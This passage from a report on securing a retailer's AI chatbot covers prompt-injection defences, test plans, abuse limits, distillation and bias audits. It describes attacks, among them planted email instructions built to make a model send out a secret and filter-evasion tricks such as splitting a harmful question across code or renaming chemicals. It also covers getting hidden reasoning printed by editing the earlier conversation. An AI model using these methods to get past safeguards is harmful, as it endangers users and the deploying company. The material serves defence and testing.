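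Classifiers try to catch malicious text before the model reads it. Ravia points out that good examples for training them are scarce, because an injection can be on any subject and in any tone or language. Tightening a classifier also makes it less useful, because it blocks more harmless text. Suppose one catches 95% of malicious emails and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. If the retailer gets 10,000 outside emails a day and five are malicious, the classifier will hide about 100 genuine emails from the assistant each day and still miss an attack about every four days. An attacker who can test wordings against the classifier will get through much more often. Nasr and colleagues used adapted attacks to get past both marking and classifiers, among other defences.

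Tool allow lists limit what a deceived model can do. The refund chatbot may call two tools, and the retailer's code rejects any other request. The chatbot remains just as useful if the list matches its job. An unsafe entry weakens the list, however, as approved Microsoft services did to the website allow lists in EchoLeak and SearchLeak. Entries can also change after approval. The Russian news report *Думаете, что знаете, какие права выдали своему ИИ-агенту* (Antipov, 2026) found that a third of the connectors linking Claude and ChatGPT to other services had changed their permissions within six weeks, with no warning to users. A company should therefore approve a specific version and set of permissions for each tool, and block the tool if either changes.

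Human confirmation suits actions that are rare and easy to understand. Microsoft recommends it for high-risk actions by agents. An employee who sees "Send this file to an unknown address?" will probably refuse. After 50 routine requests in a morning, the same employee may approve the next without reading it. Confirmation would not have stopped EchoLeak, because nobody would think to require it for displaying an answer.

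The strongest protection comes from designs in which untrusted text can't choose actions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, called CaMeL. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program listing the steps. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts the values the program needs, such as a date or an address. Ordinary code runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Before each tool call, the code checks whether each value may go to its destination.

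In tests on AgentDojo, a set of tasks in which agents handle office work, banking and travel, an agent using CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with provable security. The same kind of agent without the defence completed 84%, so adding CaMeL meant a loss of about one in 12 of the tasks the undefended agent could do. That loss seems acceptable for an assistant with access to salaries, but perhaps not for a search box on public pages.

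The proof covers which actions the system takes and where data goes, but not whether the data is true, so a stranger's email could still put a false price into a summary. The design works better for requests with the same steps every time, such as "Where is my order?", than for requests like "Read this email and do what it asks." The steps for the second request depend on what the email says, and the design forbids choosing steps that way.

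| Defence | What it would have done against EchoLeak | Main loss of usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marking untrusted text | Lowered the chance of success | Almost none |
| Injection classifier | Failed in practice | Blocks some genuine messages |
| Allow list | Failed in practice, because an approved site passed data on | Little, if the list fits the job |
| Human confirmation | Nothing, as there was no action to confirm | Delay; careless approvals |
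| Untrusted text cannot choose actions | Blocked the email's instructions and the transfer | Some tasks become impossible |

For the refund chatbot, permissions based on the user's login, an allow list of two tools, and a ban on outside links and images would be enough to contain most attacks, with marking as an easy addition. The internal assistant reads far more sensitive material and far more outside email, so the more demanding design is easier to justify there.

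### Tests to require

A reviewer should ask for results from the following tests, run on the isolated copy with invented data.

1. **Two accounts.** Testers create two customers, each with an order that contains a unique made-up word. Each customer tries to get the other's order, both in conversation and through direct requests to the lookup code. One appearance of the wrong word is a failure. The direct requests matter more, because even 300 failed attempts in conversation are compatible with a success rate of 1%. Testers should repeat this with a visitor who has not logged in and with a conversation that an employee has taken over.
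2. **The same question twice.** Both customers ask "Where is my order?" in identical words within a few seconds of each other, which exposes a badly built cache.
3. **Withdrawn rights.** Testers let an employee's account read a document through the assistant, remove its access, and ask again at once, after the next index update, in the old conversation and in a new one. The result should be a time in minutes that someone has agreed to accept.
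4. **A broken permission check.** With the permission service switched off, the assistant should return an error and no documents.
5. **Over-shared files.** From an ordinary employee's account, testers ask about salaries, dismissals and planned closures. This test needs the real files' sharing settings, so the personnel department should supervise it and decide who may see the answers.
6. **Planted instructions.** Testers put an email or a help-page comment in the copy that tells the model to send a made-up secret to a server they control. They then watch the server and not the answer, since in SearchLeak the data had gone before Copilot finished writing. They should try every way out that the product has, including links, images, files it creates and programs it runs, and keep watching for some hours in case a background process opens a file later.
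7. **Ordinary work with the defences on.** Testers give the system the same set of honest requests with and without the defences. If the protected version fails too many of them, employees may paste confidential files into some other chatbot that nobody has reviewed.

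## Limiting abuse of a running model

Inference-time abuse is misuse of a running model through its normal interface, rather than tampering with its training. A user can commit it while staying within the chatbot's access rights. Because the abuser types messages like any other customer, the retailer has to identify abuse from what people ask for, how much they use the chatbot, and how their requests fit together.

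### Four kinds of abuse

Some users ask for prohibited content, such as a threatening letter to a former partner or instructions for making a weapon. Others exhaust the system's computing capacity or budget, for example by using a shop's chatbot as a free programming assistant. The shop pays for every answer, and other customers may have to wait.

A competitor may also copy a model by collecting a large number of its answers and training another model on them. This technique, called distillation, is legitimate in itself, and developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Lastly, a user may try to extract the system prompt or passages from the model's training data.

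| Abuse | Who bears the harm | Signal | Main control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited content | People outside the conversation | Forbidden subjects; repeated rewording after a refusal | Input and output filters |
| Exhaustion | Retailer and waiting customers | High use of computing or money by one account | Limits on use and spending |
| Copying | The model's developer | Similar requests from many accounts | Account checks; comparison across accounts |
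| Extraction | People named in the data; the developer | Requests to repeat or continue hidden text | Keep secrets out; check the outputs |

The best way to protect a system prompt is to leave secrets out of it. After the incident in May 2025, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, so a developer can evidently plan to run a chatbot whose instructions anyone can read. If the retailer's prompt contains a discount code or a password, engineers should move that secret into ordinary code.

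Training data is harder to protect because nobody can simply delete a single sentence from a trained model. ETSI recommends that developers check whether outputs let users reverse engineer the training data or non-public aspects of the model. If the retailer fine-tuned a model on support conversations, it could first add a few invented customers with unique addresses to the data, then try to make the trained model repeat those addresses. If the model didn't repeat them, that would be reassuring, but it wouldn't prove that the model can't reveal a real address.

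### Why limits on requests are not enough

To limit abuse, websites commonly cap how many requests each user can send. This works when requests take roughly the same amount of computation, but one request to a language model can take 100 or more times as much as another.

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, unrelated to the digital passes of the same name. A user limited to 60 requests a minute can consume 60,000 tokens a minute if each request uses 1,000 tokens, or 6 million if each uses 100,000. If the supplier charges 3 euros per million tokens, the retailer pays 18 cents a minute in the first case and 18 euros in the second.

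Published advice often goes no further than limiting request rates, and a company that follows it could still receive a very large bill. ETSI requires developers who offer outside access to a model to control attacks through that interface, and gives rate limiting as an example. *A seven-step checklist to get your generative AI application security-ready* (Saputra, Thaiw and Ng, 2025) advises start-ups to control the rate of requests and set alerts on request volume, response time and errors.

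Suitable limits start from honest use. The refund for the broken kettle took three inferences and two tool calls. Suppose the context begins at 3,000 tokens and each step adds 500. The model then reads 3,000, 3,500 and 4,000 tokens, or 10,500 in total, because the application sends the whole context again each time. Suppose also that in a trial 99 out of 100 customers used fewer than 50,000 tokens a day, and that 1,000 conversations a day averaged 20,000 tokens each, for a daily cost of 60 euros. The retailer might choose these limits:

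| What to limit | Honest use | Limit | At the limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length of one message | Under 300 tokens | 2,000 | Ask the customer to shorten it |
| Inferences per message | 3 | 8 | Pass to staff |
| Tool calls per message | 2 | 5 | Pass to staff |
| Tokens per customer per day | Under 50,000 | 100,000 | Offer ordinary help-page search |
| Spending per customer per day | Under 15 cents | 30 cents | Offer ordinary help-page search |
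| Total spending per day | 60 euros | 150 euros | Alert staff; restrict new users |

The limit on inferences matters most for agents that loop. One question from an honest customer could start a loop if the order database fails and returns "try again" each time. The model may keep trying, and each attempt makes the context longer, so the cost rises faster than the number of steps. After *n* steps the model has read 3,000*n* + 250*n*(*n* − 1) tokens. Eight steps use 38,000 tokens and cost about 11 cents, whereas 200 steps use 10.55 million and cost about 32 euros.

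The retailer's code should also stop the agent when it makes the same tool call for a third time and gets the same result. This ends simple loops early, but misses an agent that changes one word on each attempt or alternates between two tools. The limit of eight stops both. An agent that writes software may need hundreds of steps, so its developer would do better to set a budget for each task and have a person check progress before extending it.

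A total spending limit protects the retailer from a large bill, but it can also let an attacker shut down the chatbot for everyone. An attacker with 500 accounts, each spending its full 30 cents, could use up the 150-euro limit. The retailer can reduce this risk by reserving most of the budget for customers who have bought something and giving visitors who have not logged in a small shared allowance.

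### What filters read

Usage limits don't stop a short request for dangerous instructions. An input filter checks a message before the model answers it. Blocking a message at this stage saves the computation needed to generate an answer, but the filter has to predict from the message alone whether the answer would be harmful. An output filter checks the actual answer, but may misclassify it without the question.

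*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways attackers got past the filters in an earlier system at Anthropic. Some attackers scattered pieces of a harmful question through a computer program and asked the model to put them together. The input filter missed the question because each piece looked harmless. Others had the model replace the names of chemicals with innocent words such as "food flavourings", so a filter that checked only the answer missed the harmful content.

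These disguises also made the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly without a disguise, but only 32.3% and 49% under two such attacks. The gap between the two attacks worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find a disguise that reduces accuracy less.

Anthropic's remedy was a filter that reads the answer together with the question as the model writes. Testers found high-risk weaknesses in it less than half as often per attempt as in the earlier pair of filters, but it needed 50% more computation.

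### The base-rate problem

When attacks are rare, most of a filter's alarms can be false even if it wrongly flags only a small share of harmless messages. Suppose a filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. If it checks one million messages, 100 of which are attacks, it catches 95 attacks and wrongly flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless messages. Fewer than 1% of its 10,094 alarms are real.

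Most alarms are false because attacks are rare. Catching all 100 attacks would add only five real alarms. Reducing the false alarm rate to 0.1% would help far more, because about 1,000 harmless messages would be flagged and nearly one alarm in 11 would be real.

If the retailer blocks every flagged message, it blocks about 105 harmless messages for each attack it stops. That may be acceptable when the attack could help someone build a weapon, or when the customer can rephrase the question. It would be a bad trade-off if the filter were meant to catch swearing and blocked a customer asking whether a smoking kettle was dangerous.

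Having a person review every alarm isn't realistic either. At two minutes each, 10,094 alarms would take one person 42 eight-hour days. That person would see about one real attack in every 106 alarms, and might well start dismissing them without reading them properly.

A second, more careful filter can check the messages the first one flags. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to the first filter's, about 90 real attacks and 100 harmless messages remain flagged, so nearly half of the flags are correct. In practice, two filters often make the same mistakes, for instance by reacting to the same alarming word.

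Account-level signals help for a similar reason. Suppose the million messages come from 100,000 customers who send ten each, and ten of them send all 100 attacks. If staff look only at accounts with at least four flagged messages, they will almost certainly see all ten attackers and probably no one else.

This result depends on false alarms occurring at random. A pharmacist who asks about medicines every day may trigger the filter every day, so the retailer should have a person read the conversations before it closes an account. The method also fails if the attackers use 100 accounts and send one attack from each.

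### Measurements of filters in use

Anthropic's newer filter has two stages. The first is a linear probe, a small calculation on numbers the model already produces while writing an answer, so it adds almost no computation. It passes suspicious conversations to a second stage, which combines the probe's score with the output of a separate language model. The researchers found that the mistakes of the probe and the language model are less correlated than those of two separate language models.

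Anthropic tested the filter on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, in a shadow deployment, where the filter scored messages but its decisions did not take effect. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. The complete filter flagged 0.05% of traffic, compared with 0.38% for the first published version of the system, which added 23% to computing costs.

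Cunningham and colleagues compare four designs. Computing cost is relative to the earlier pair of filters, an improved form of that first version.

| Design | Relative computing cost | High-risk weaknesses per 100,000 attempts | Live traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| One filter reading question and answer | 150% | 0.89 | 0.038% |
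| Small filter, then larger one | 27.8% | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and larger filter | 3.5% | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The newest design's clearest advantage is that it needs less computing than the earlier filters. If those filters added about as much computing as the first version, the newest design would add less than 1%. The evidence that it is also the most robust is weaker, because chance could easily explain the difference in test results. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 for the previous design.

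No tester in the reward programme found a single method that worked on all eight target questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Experts outside the programme did find such methods for the design that combines a small filter with a larger one, using automated tools and considerable effort. Testing against a fixed list of attacks can reveal a weak filter, but because attackers adapt, passing the test doesn't prove that a filter is strong.

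In a million messages, a filter that flags 0.05% raises 500 alarms. If those included all 100 attacks, one alarm in five would be real. The retailer can't assume that its own filter would do as well, because Anthropic's was built for a narrow set of subjects and uses a probe that needs access to the model's internal calculations, which the supplier has but the retailer doesn't.

### Copying Claude through thousands of accounts

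Filters that judge one conversation at a time are badly suited to detecting model copying, because each request can look innocent. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt asking for expert data analysis with complete reasoning. The prompt is ordinary on its own, but it suggests training data collection when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations. In that February disclosure, Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax.

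According to Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), operators affiliated with Alibaba conducted over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. Each request included a fixed prompt that made Claude write out its reasoning before the answer. The operators used the results to help train Alibaba's Qwen models. At its peak, the operation made nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

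The operation made at most about 860 exchanges per account per day, or one every 100 seconds. A limit of 60 requests a minute would have allowed about 100 times as many. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the operators quickly moved their traffic to a second pool.

These figures come from a competitor of Alibaba. Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), also accuse Alibaba of copying American models, but their joint advisory describes activity from late 2025. It therefore supports the general accusation but not the count of 151 million.

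The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, usage that is heavy for the price of a subscription, and traffic on the scale of a large business. They also advise developers to share information, because those copying a model spread their requests across several services.

A more questionable recommendation is to subtly alter the answers given to suspected copiers. This makes the stolen data less valuable, but some suspects will be honest customers. They could complain about a refusal, but they may rely on a slightly worse answer without knowing anything is wrong.

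Anthropic has restricted how customers can handle Claude's reasoning. The service returns the reasoning in encrypted form, and a customer's program sends it back with the next message. People trying to copy the reasoning found that they could get Claude to print it by editing the earlier conversation. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the service now rejects a request if the system prompt, tools or messages before the reasoning have changed. The rule covers API accounts created since August 31, 2026 on several models, and all API accounts on Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2.

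Honest developers bear some of the burden. A program that shortens old messages to save space may now get errors until someone rewrites it. The developer can drop the reasoning instead, but the model may then produce many more tokens.

Early evidence in Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) suggests that its new methods cut the data that copiers collect by about 90 to 99%. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) reports a false alarm rate below 0.1% and adds that customers may have to pay for requests that Anthropic wrongly blocks. A rate just under 0.1% could still mean nearly 1,000 blocked requests in every million harmless ones. The reduction is hard for Anthropic to measure because it can count only the copying it recognises.

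The retailer has no model to steal, but it holds an API key, the secret code that gives its program access to the supplier's model. Anthropic found that people who copy models often use keys stolen from legitimate companies. A thief with the retailer's key can send requests straight to the supplier and bypass every limit in the retailer's code, so the retailer also needs a spending limit in its supplier account and a quick way to replace the key.

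### Suspending accounts fairly

Suspension stops an abuser only until they open another account, and it can do lasting harm to a customer who did nothing wrong. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists warnings, suspension and termination as possible responses. It also gives figures for the second half of 2025. A Chinese report, 新智元's *离谱，Claude半年封杀1140万账号！申诉后仅4.2万翻案* (2026), gives the figures Anthropic published for the first half of 2026.

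| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The low success rate could mean that appeals are almost pointless, as the Chinese report concludes, or equally that most of the bans were correct. The figures aren't enough to tell which, because about 96% of banned users never appealed. Many of them presumably ran fraudulent accounts, but others may not have known how to appeal or may have thought it wasn't worth the trouble. Still, the share of successful appeals rose, which suggests that Anthropic should check whether its detection became less accurate as the number of bans grew.

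A company could better estimate what share of its bans are wrong by having a person review a random sample, including bans that nobody appealed. If 10 out of 500 were wrong, the rate for all bans would probably be about 2%.

The retailer should also suspend as little as possible. A customer who abuses the chatbot can lose access to it and keep the rest of their shop account. Suspending the whole account over a false alarm could prevent someone from returning a faulty kettle or seeing an order they have paid for.

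### What a reviewer should see

The retailer should show that its limits work under load, because a limit that holds for one request at a time can fail when many arrive together. Suppose a customer has 10,000 tokens left and sends 50 requests at once. If the code deducts tokens only after each answer, all 50 requests will pass the check. The code should reserve the most tokens a request could use before it calls the model, then return any unused tokens afterwards. Testers can send such a burst, along with one enormous message and a question that calls a tool that always returns an error, then compare the supplier's bill with the limits. They should also confirm that other customers still get answers during the simulated attack.

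The reviewer should be able to find an abuse contact on the website without logging in, since the person who received a threatening letter may not be a customer. ETSI separately requires a public policy for reporting security weaknesses. Someone needs to read both abuse and security reports, and a test report sent on a Saturday night would show how long that takes. The retailer also needs a contact at its supplier, because the supplier may notice a stolen key first.

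The suspension procedure should specify which employees can suspend an account, what evidence they need and how soon someone else must decide an appeal. ETSI recommends telling users which uses are prohibited, and this makes a suspension easier to justify. In an urgent case, staff may have to suspend an account before examining the evidence, so the procedure should also specify when they will examine it.

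Finally, staff need a way to switch off one feature. Saputra and colleagues recommend an "Andon cord", named after the cord that factory workers pull to stop a production line, which can turn off a model, restore an earlier version or put the system into a safe mode. For the retailer, a separate switch for refunds would be more useful than one for the whole chatbot, because employees will hesitate less to use a switch that does not cut off every customer. The employee on duty should be able to use it without waiting for a new software release. The reviewer can ask for a demonstration on the test copy. With refunds off, the payment code should reject every refund request, while the chatbot continues to answer questions about delivery and tells customers how to reach a person.

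## Testing and monitoring for biased outputs

Filters, spending limits and refund rules can all work as the engineers intended and still treat some groups of customers worse than others. "Bias" is too vague a word to test for, so a reviewer has to decide what unequal treatment would look like in the product. It can take three forms:

- unequal decisions, as when the chatbot refuses refunds to one group more often than to another with equally good claims
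- unequal quality of service, as when it gives the right return period in 98% of English conversations but only 90% of Polish ones
- demeaning or slanted content, as when it explains payment by instalments to customers with foreign-sounding names who asked only for the price

Testers can count refusals and wrong answers. Whether a sentence is demeaning is a matter of judgement, and people will sometimes disagree.

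### Measures of unequal decisions

A group's selection rate is the share of its requests that the system approves. Reviewers can compare two groups in several ways:

| Measure | Formula | Value if the groups are equal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difference in selection rates | Group A's selection rate − group B's | 0 |
| Impact ratio | A group's selection rate ÷ the highest group's | 1 |
| Difference in error rates | Share of valid claims refused in group B − the same share in group A | 0 |

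US agencies have long used the four-fifths rule, under which an impact ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence that a hiring procedure harms a group. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits* that this is a rule of thumb, not the legal standard for discrimination.

Equal selection rates and equal error rates can conflict. Suppose 80% of group A's refund claims are valid but only 60% of group B's, perhaps because the returns page exists only in English and more of group B's customers misread it. The chatbot approves 95% of valid claims and 10% of invalid ones in both groups, so it approves 78% of group A's claims and 61% of group B's. The impact ratio is 0.78, which fails the four-fifths rule, even though the chatbot's error rates on valid and invalid claims are the same for both groups.

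If *v* is the share of a group's claims that are valid, *t* the share of valid claims approved and *f* the share of invalid claims approved, the group's selection rate is *f* + *v*(*t* − *f*). When *t* and *f* are the same for both groups, the gap in selection rates is the difference in *v* multiplied by (*t* − *f*). The gap is zero only if both groups have the same share of valid claims or the chatbot approves valid and invalid claims at the same rate. To equalise the selection rates in this example, the retailer would have to refuse more valid claims from group A or pay more invalid claims from group B.

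For refunds, error rates are the better measure, because a customer with a valid claim is owed the money. But staff have to check a sample of claims to find out which were valid. With the applicant-ranking tool, the retailer never learns how well rejected applicants would have done the job, so it may have little to compare except selection rates.

### A five-point gap in refunds

Suppose the chatbot approves 80% of refund requests from one group and 75% from another. The impact ratio is 0.75 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.94, which passes the four-fifths rule. But the rule is lenient when a system approves most requests. Here the chatbot refuses 20% of requests from the first group and 25% from the second, so requests from the second group are a quarter more likely to be refused.

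A small test would probably miss this gap. Reviewers usually want a test that raises a false alarm no more than 5% of the time when there is no gap, and that detects a real gap of the size they care about 80% of the time (80% power). The number of cases needed in each group is approximately:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,100

The first two numbers come from the chosen false alarm rate and power. With only 200 cases per group, the test would miss the gap nearly four times out of five. At 2,000 refund requests a month, the retailer would have enough cases in a little over a month if the groups were equally large, but it would need more than three months if the second group made only a tenth of the requests.

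If the retailer finds the five-point gap with the 1,100 cases per group, the true gap is probably between 1.5 and 8.5 points. The reviewer shouldn't approve the chatbot just because it passes the four-fifths rule, or conclude from the gap alone that the chatbot discriminates. The next step is for staff to read a sample of claims from both groups, without seeing the chatbot's decisions, and judge which were valid.

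If the chatbot refuses valid claims equally often in both groups, the gap comes from the claims themselves. The reviewer should still ask whether the retailer caused the difference, for instance by not translating its returns page. If the chatbot refuses valid claims more often in the second group, perhaps because those customers describe damage in fewer words, engineers need to fix it. Until they do, the retailer can have staff check every refusal. If the groups are the same size, staff would check about 450 refusals a month, which takes about 38 hours at five minutes each and seems a reasonable amount of work for launching on time.

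GitLab's ethics principles for AI features tell teams to test for bias before deployment and to refuse to deploy a feature "if bias is apparent". They don't specify how large a gap in test results must be to count as bias. A team that sets this threshold after seeing its results will be tempted to choose one its product passes.

### Changing only a name, a dialect or a language

Real customers differ in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why a system treats two groups differently. Testers can avoid this problem by sending the same request twice and changing only one detail. For example, a retailer could submit a claim about a broken kettle once as Anna and once as Amina.

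Only pairs in which the two decisions differ are evidence of a gap. If *b* pairs produce a refund only under the first name and *c* pairs only under the second, McNemar's test statistic is (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*). A result above 3.84 would occur by chance less than about 5% of the time. If 14 of 200 pairs produce a refund only for Anna and four only for Amina, the gap is again five points and the statistic is 4.5. Because the cases in each pair differ only in the name, 200 pairs can reveal a gap that would otherwise take about 1,100 separate cases per group to detect.

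For a dialect test, a speaker of the dialect rewrites each request without changing the facts. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research by Hofmann and colleagues in which models suggested less prestigious jobs when given text in African American English. An instruction to be fair hid the bias only at a surface level.

Testing a system in several languages mainly reveals unequal quality. Native speakers should write the test requests, since machine translation tends to produce tidier sentences than customers do, and should include questions that arise only in one country, such as those about local rules on returns. Microsoft has been collecting data for languages that are poorly represented in training text, and helped launch a public ranking of speech recognition systems that initially covers 39 African languages. A general ranking can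 help a retailer choose a model, but the retailer still has to test its own help pages and prompts in each language.

### Users' names in ChatGPT

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), an early large name test from OpenAI, studied whether ChatGPT answered users differently depending on their own first names. The researchers took the opening messages of real chats, including 1.1 million English prompts from paying users, and generated new answers as if the user had a different name. The names suggested one of two genders and one of four racial or ethnic groups. The study covered six models and 66 common tasks, such as writing a CV.

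There were too many answers for people to read, so the researchers used another language model to assess whether giving one answer to a woman and another to a man, for the same prompt, would reflect a harmful stereotype. Such pairs can occur by chance. If a chatbot suggests nursing half the time and medicine half the time to everyone, a quarter of random pairs will suggest nursing to the woman and medicine to the man, and another quarter will do the reverse. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted the reverse pairs from the stereotyped ones.

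The rate of harmful gender stereotypes was below 0.1% for every model on random English prompts, but higher in open-ended tasks. When users asked for a story, the rate was above 2% for the older GPT-3.5-turbo and below 1% for the other models. The researchers found no significant differences in answer quality by gender or race. They also tested models before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards preferred answers, and found biases roughly three to 12 times as large as in the finished versions.

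The low overall rate is reassuring, but it covers only part of what people do with ChatGPT. Eloundou and colleagues tested only the first message of each chat, because a different first answer could change what the user wrote next, and their 66 tasks covered about a third of prompts. OpenAI was testing its own product on private chats, so outsiders can repeat the method but cannot check the numbers.

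The retailer can often remove the name from the model's input. A model can decide whether a broken kettle qualifies for a refund without the customer's name, and the retailer's code can add the name to the greeting afterwards. The customer's writing style would still reach the model.

### Two studies of hiring

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested for racial bias in hiring decisions by 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. They collected about 6,000 US advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. They asked each model for a yes-or-no decision on inviting each applicant to a telephone interview, and set the temperature to zero to minimise random variation.

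Out of 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, chose only the white-named applicant in 953 and only the Black-named applicant in 443, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names, and nine significantly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. Two of those nine results were no longer significant after a correction for testing multiple models.

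The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while 10 of the 12 newer models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models and suggest that changes in training caused it. The evidence for a reversal is weak because only one model represents the older generation, and they did not test the cause. The results still give reviewers good reason to look for bias in both directions and to repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model.

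An average gap can also hide how often changing the name changes the decision. Llama-3.1-8B made different decisions within 3,643 pairs (15%), but its gap was only 3.01 points because most of those differences cancelled out. Some of the differences may have been random, since a model's output can vary slightly even at temperature zero. Testers should submit some identical requests twice to measure that variation, and report the share of pairs with different decisions along with the gap.

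Keita and colleagues turned each of 2,484 anonymised CVs into 12 versions, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions had the same work history, education and skills but differed in name, title, pronouns, affiliations and descriptive words. For example, a man might be described as "technical" and a woman as "understanding". Five models, acting as either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert, estimated a salary, recommended jobs and wrote a short assessment.

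Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary in both roles, by 0.98% to 2.82%. In a smaller experiment on 300 CVs, the researchers varied the descriptive words separately from the name, title and pronouns. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptive words accounted for the rest. A test that changed only names would have missed much of the difference. But the descriptive words came from a language model, and nobody had checked with human readers how typical they were.

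Most of the newer models in Gao and colleagues' audit favoured women for interviews, whereas all five in Keita and colleagues' study gave men higher salaries. The two designs differ too much for a direct comparison, but even within the second study, the same changes affected salaries, job lists and written assessments differently. A reviewer should therefore test the output that the company will use, which for the retailer's ranking tool is who gets into the top 20.

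### What paired tests miss

Paired tests can't detect a rule that treats everyone alike but harms one group more. Suppose the ranking tool marks down anyone with a two-year gap in employment. Changing the name on a CV from Anna to Adam doesn't change the score, because both versions have the same gap. If more women than men take time off to care for children, the tool will still reject more women. Only comparing results across real applicants, or a realistic sample, would reveal this.

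A name may also fail to signal the group the tester intends. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group from the full CV. The models recognised the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions almost every time, but the Native American versions only 48% of the time. If a test finds no gap for Native American applicants, that might only mean the models didn't notice the difference. Age and disability are even harder to signal with a name.

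Most paired tests also check only the model's first answer. They don't show whether a chatbot's replies become curt when a customer needs five messages to explain a problem, or whether a manager trusts a high ranking more for some applicants than for others.

### Monitoring when nobody knows who belongs to which group

Some of these problems become visible only after release. The retailer then has thousands of real decisions to study, but it doesn't know its customers' ethnicity and usually has no reason to ask. It has four partial substitutes for that information.

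A company can invite a sample of customers to state their group voluntarily after their claims have closed, but the people who answer may differ from those who don't. Gerchick and colleagues calculate how much this could matter by assuming that everyone with missing data belongs to one group. Suppose 400 customers in group B answer, of whom 300 (75%) got a refund, and another 100 customers decline to state a group. If all 100 belonged to group B, its approval rate could be anywhere from 60% (300 ÷ 500) to 80% (400 ÷ 500), depending on how many of them got refunds. If group A's rate is 80%, the impact ratio could be as low as 0.75 or as high as 1. This is the worst case, but a reviewer who sees only the reported 75% would not know how uncertain it is.

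A proxy is information the retailer already has that is associated with group membership, such as a first name or a delivery area. Proxies tend to make gaps look smaller. If a proxy puts 80% of people in the right one of two equal groups, approval rates of 80% and 75% will appear as 79% and 76%. Detecting that three-point gap takes about 3,000 cases per group. Proxies also put a guess about someone's ethnicity into a database, so the retailer should use them only for totals. The language of the conversation is much easier to monitor because the retailer knows it directly.

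Scheduled test prompts need no customer data. The retailer can add paired requests to the nightly set it already runs to detect changes in the model. These tests can find a new gap within a day, but only in situations the retailer has thought to include.

Complaints and appeals come from real cases, including ones testers did not anticipate. If staff overturn 30% of appealed refusals in Polish conversations and 10% in English ones, something is probably wrong with the Polish service. But the number of complaints is a poor measure of harm, because people who struggle with the language may also struggle to complain.

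### Privacy and the errors of a model used as judge

Customers have good reason to object to a shop that records their ethnicity. The data could leak, or someone could later use it for advertising or for the discrimination it was meant to reveal. EU law restricts the processing of such data for these reasons. But a company that doesn't collect this data can discriminate without anyone noticing.

The retailer can address most of the objection to collecting ethnicity data by making the survey voluntary, storing responses apart from customer accounts, and deleting them once analysts have calculated the totals. It should also avoid publishing results for very small groups, since a total for three people may identify them. Collecting ethnicity would be hard to justify for the help-page search, where paired tests and checks by language are enough, but the case is much stronger for the ranking tool.

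Using a model to read conversations reduces the number of employees who see them. Eloundou and colleagues had a model analyse private chats after removing personal details, and showed human raters only chats that were already public. When the researchers told the model which group had received each answer, it labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, and often did so again after they swapped the groups. They got better results by hiding the groups and showing the model each pair of answers in both orders. The model's ratings then agreed closely with people's on gender, but less well on race.

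A judge's errors can also create a false gap. Suppose the judge wrongly marks 2% of polite English answers as rude and 6% of polite Polish ones. The retailer would see a four-point gap even if every answer was polite. Speakers of each language should therefore check a sample of perhaps 200 answers, including some that the judge passed.

### Alerts and who responds

A measurement protects customers only if someone acts on it. An alert needs a threshold, a named owner and a first response, all agreed before release. The retailer might choose these:

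| Signal | Alert | Owner | First response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nightly paired refund requests | Gap that chance would produce less than once in 1,000 nights | Head of customer service | Staff check all refusals from that day; engineers read the changed pairs |
| Weekly accuracy by language | One language five points below the best for two weeks | Help-page editor | Correct the pages; offer staff help in that language |
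| Appeals | Staff overturn refusals in one language twice as often as in another, with at least 30 appeals in each | Head of customer service | Recheck recent refusals in that language |
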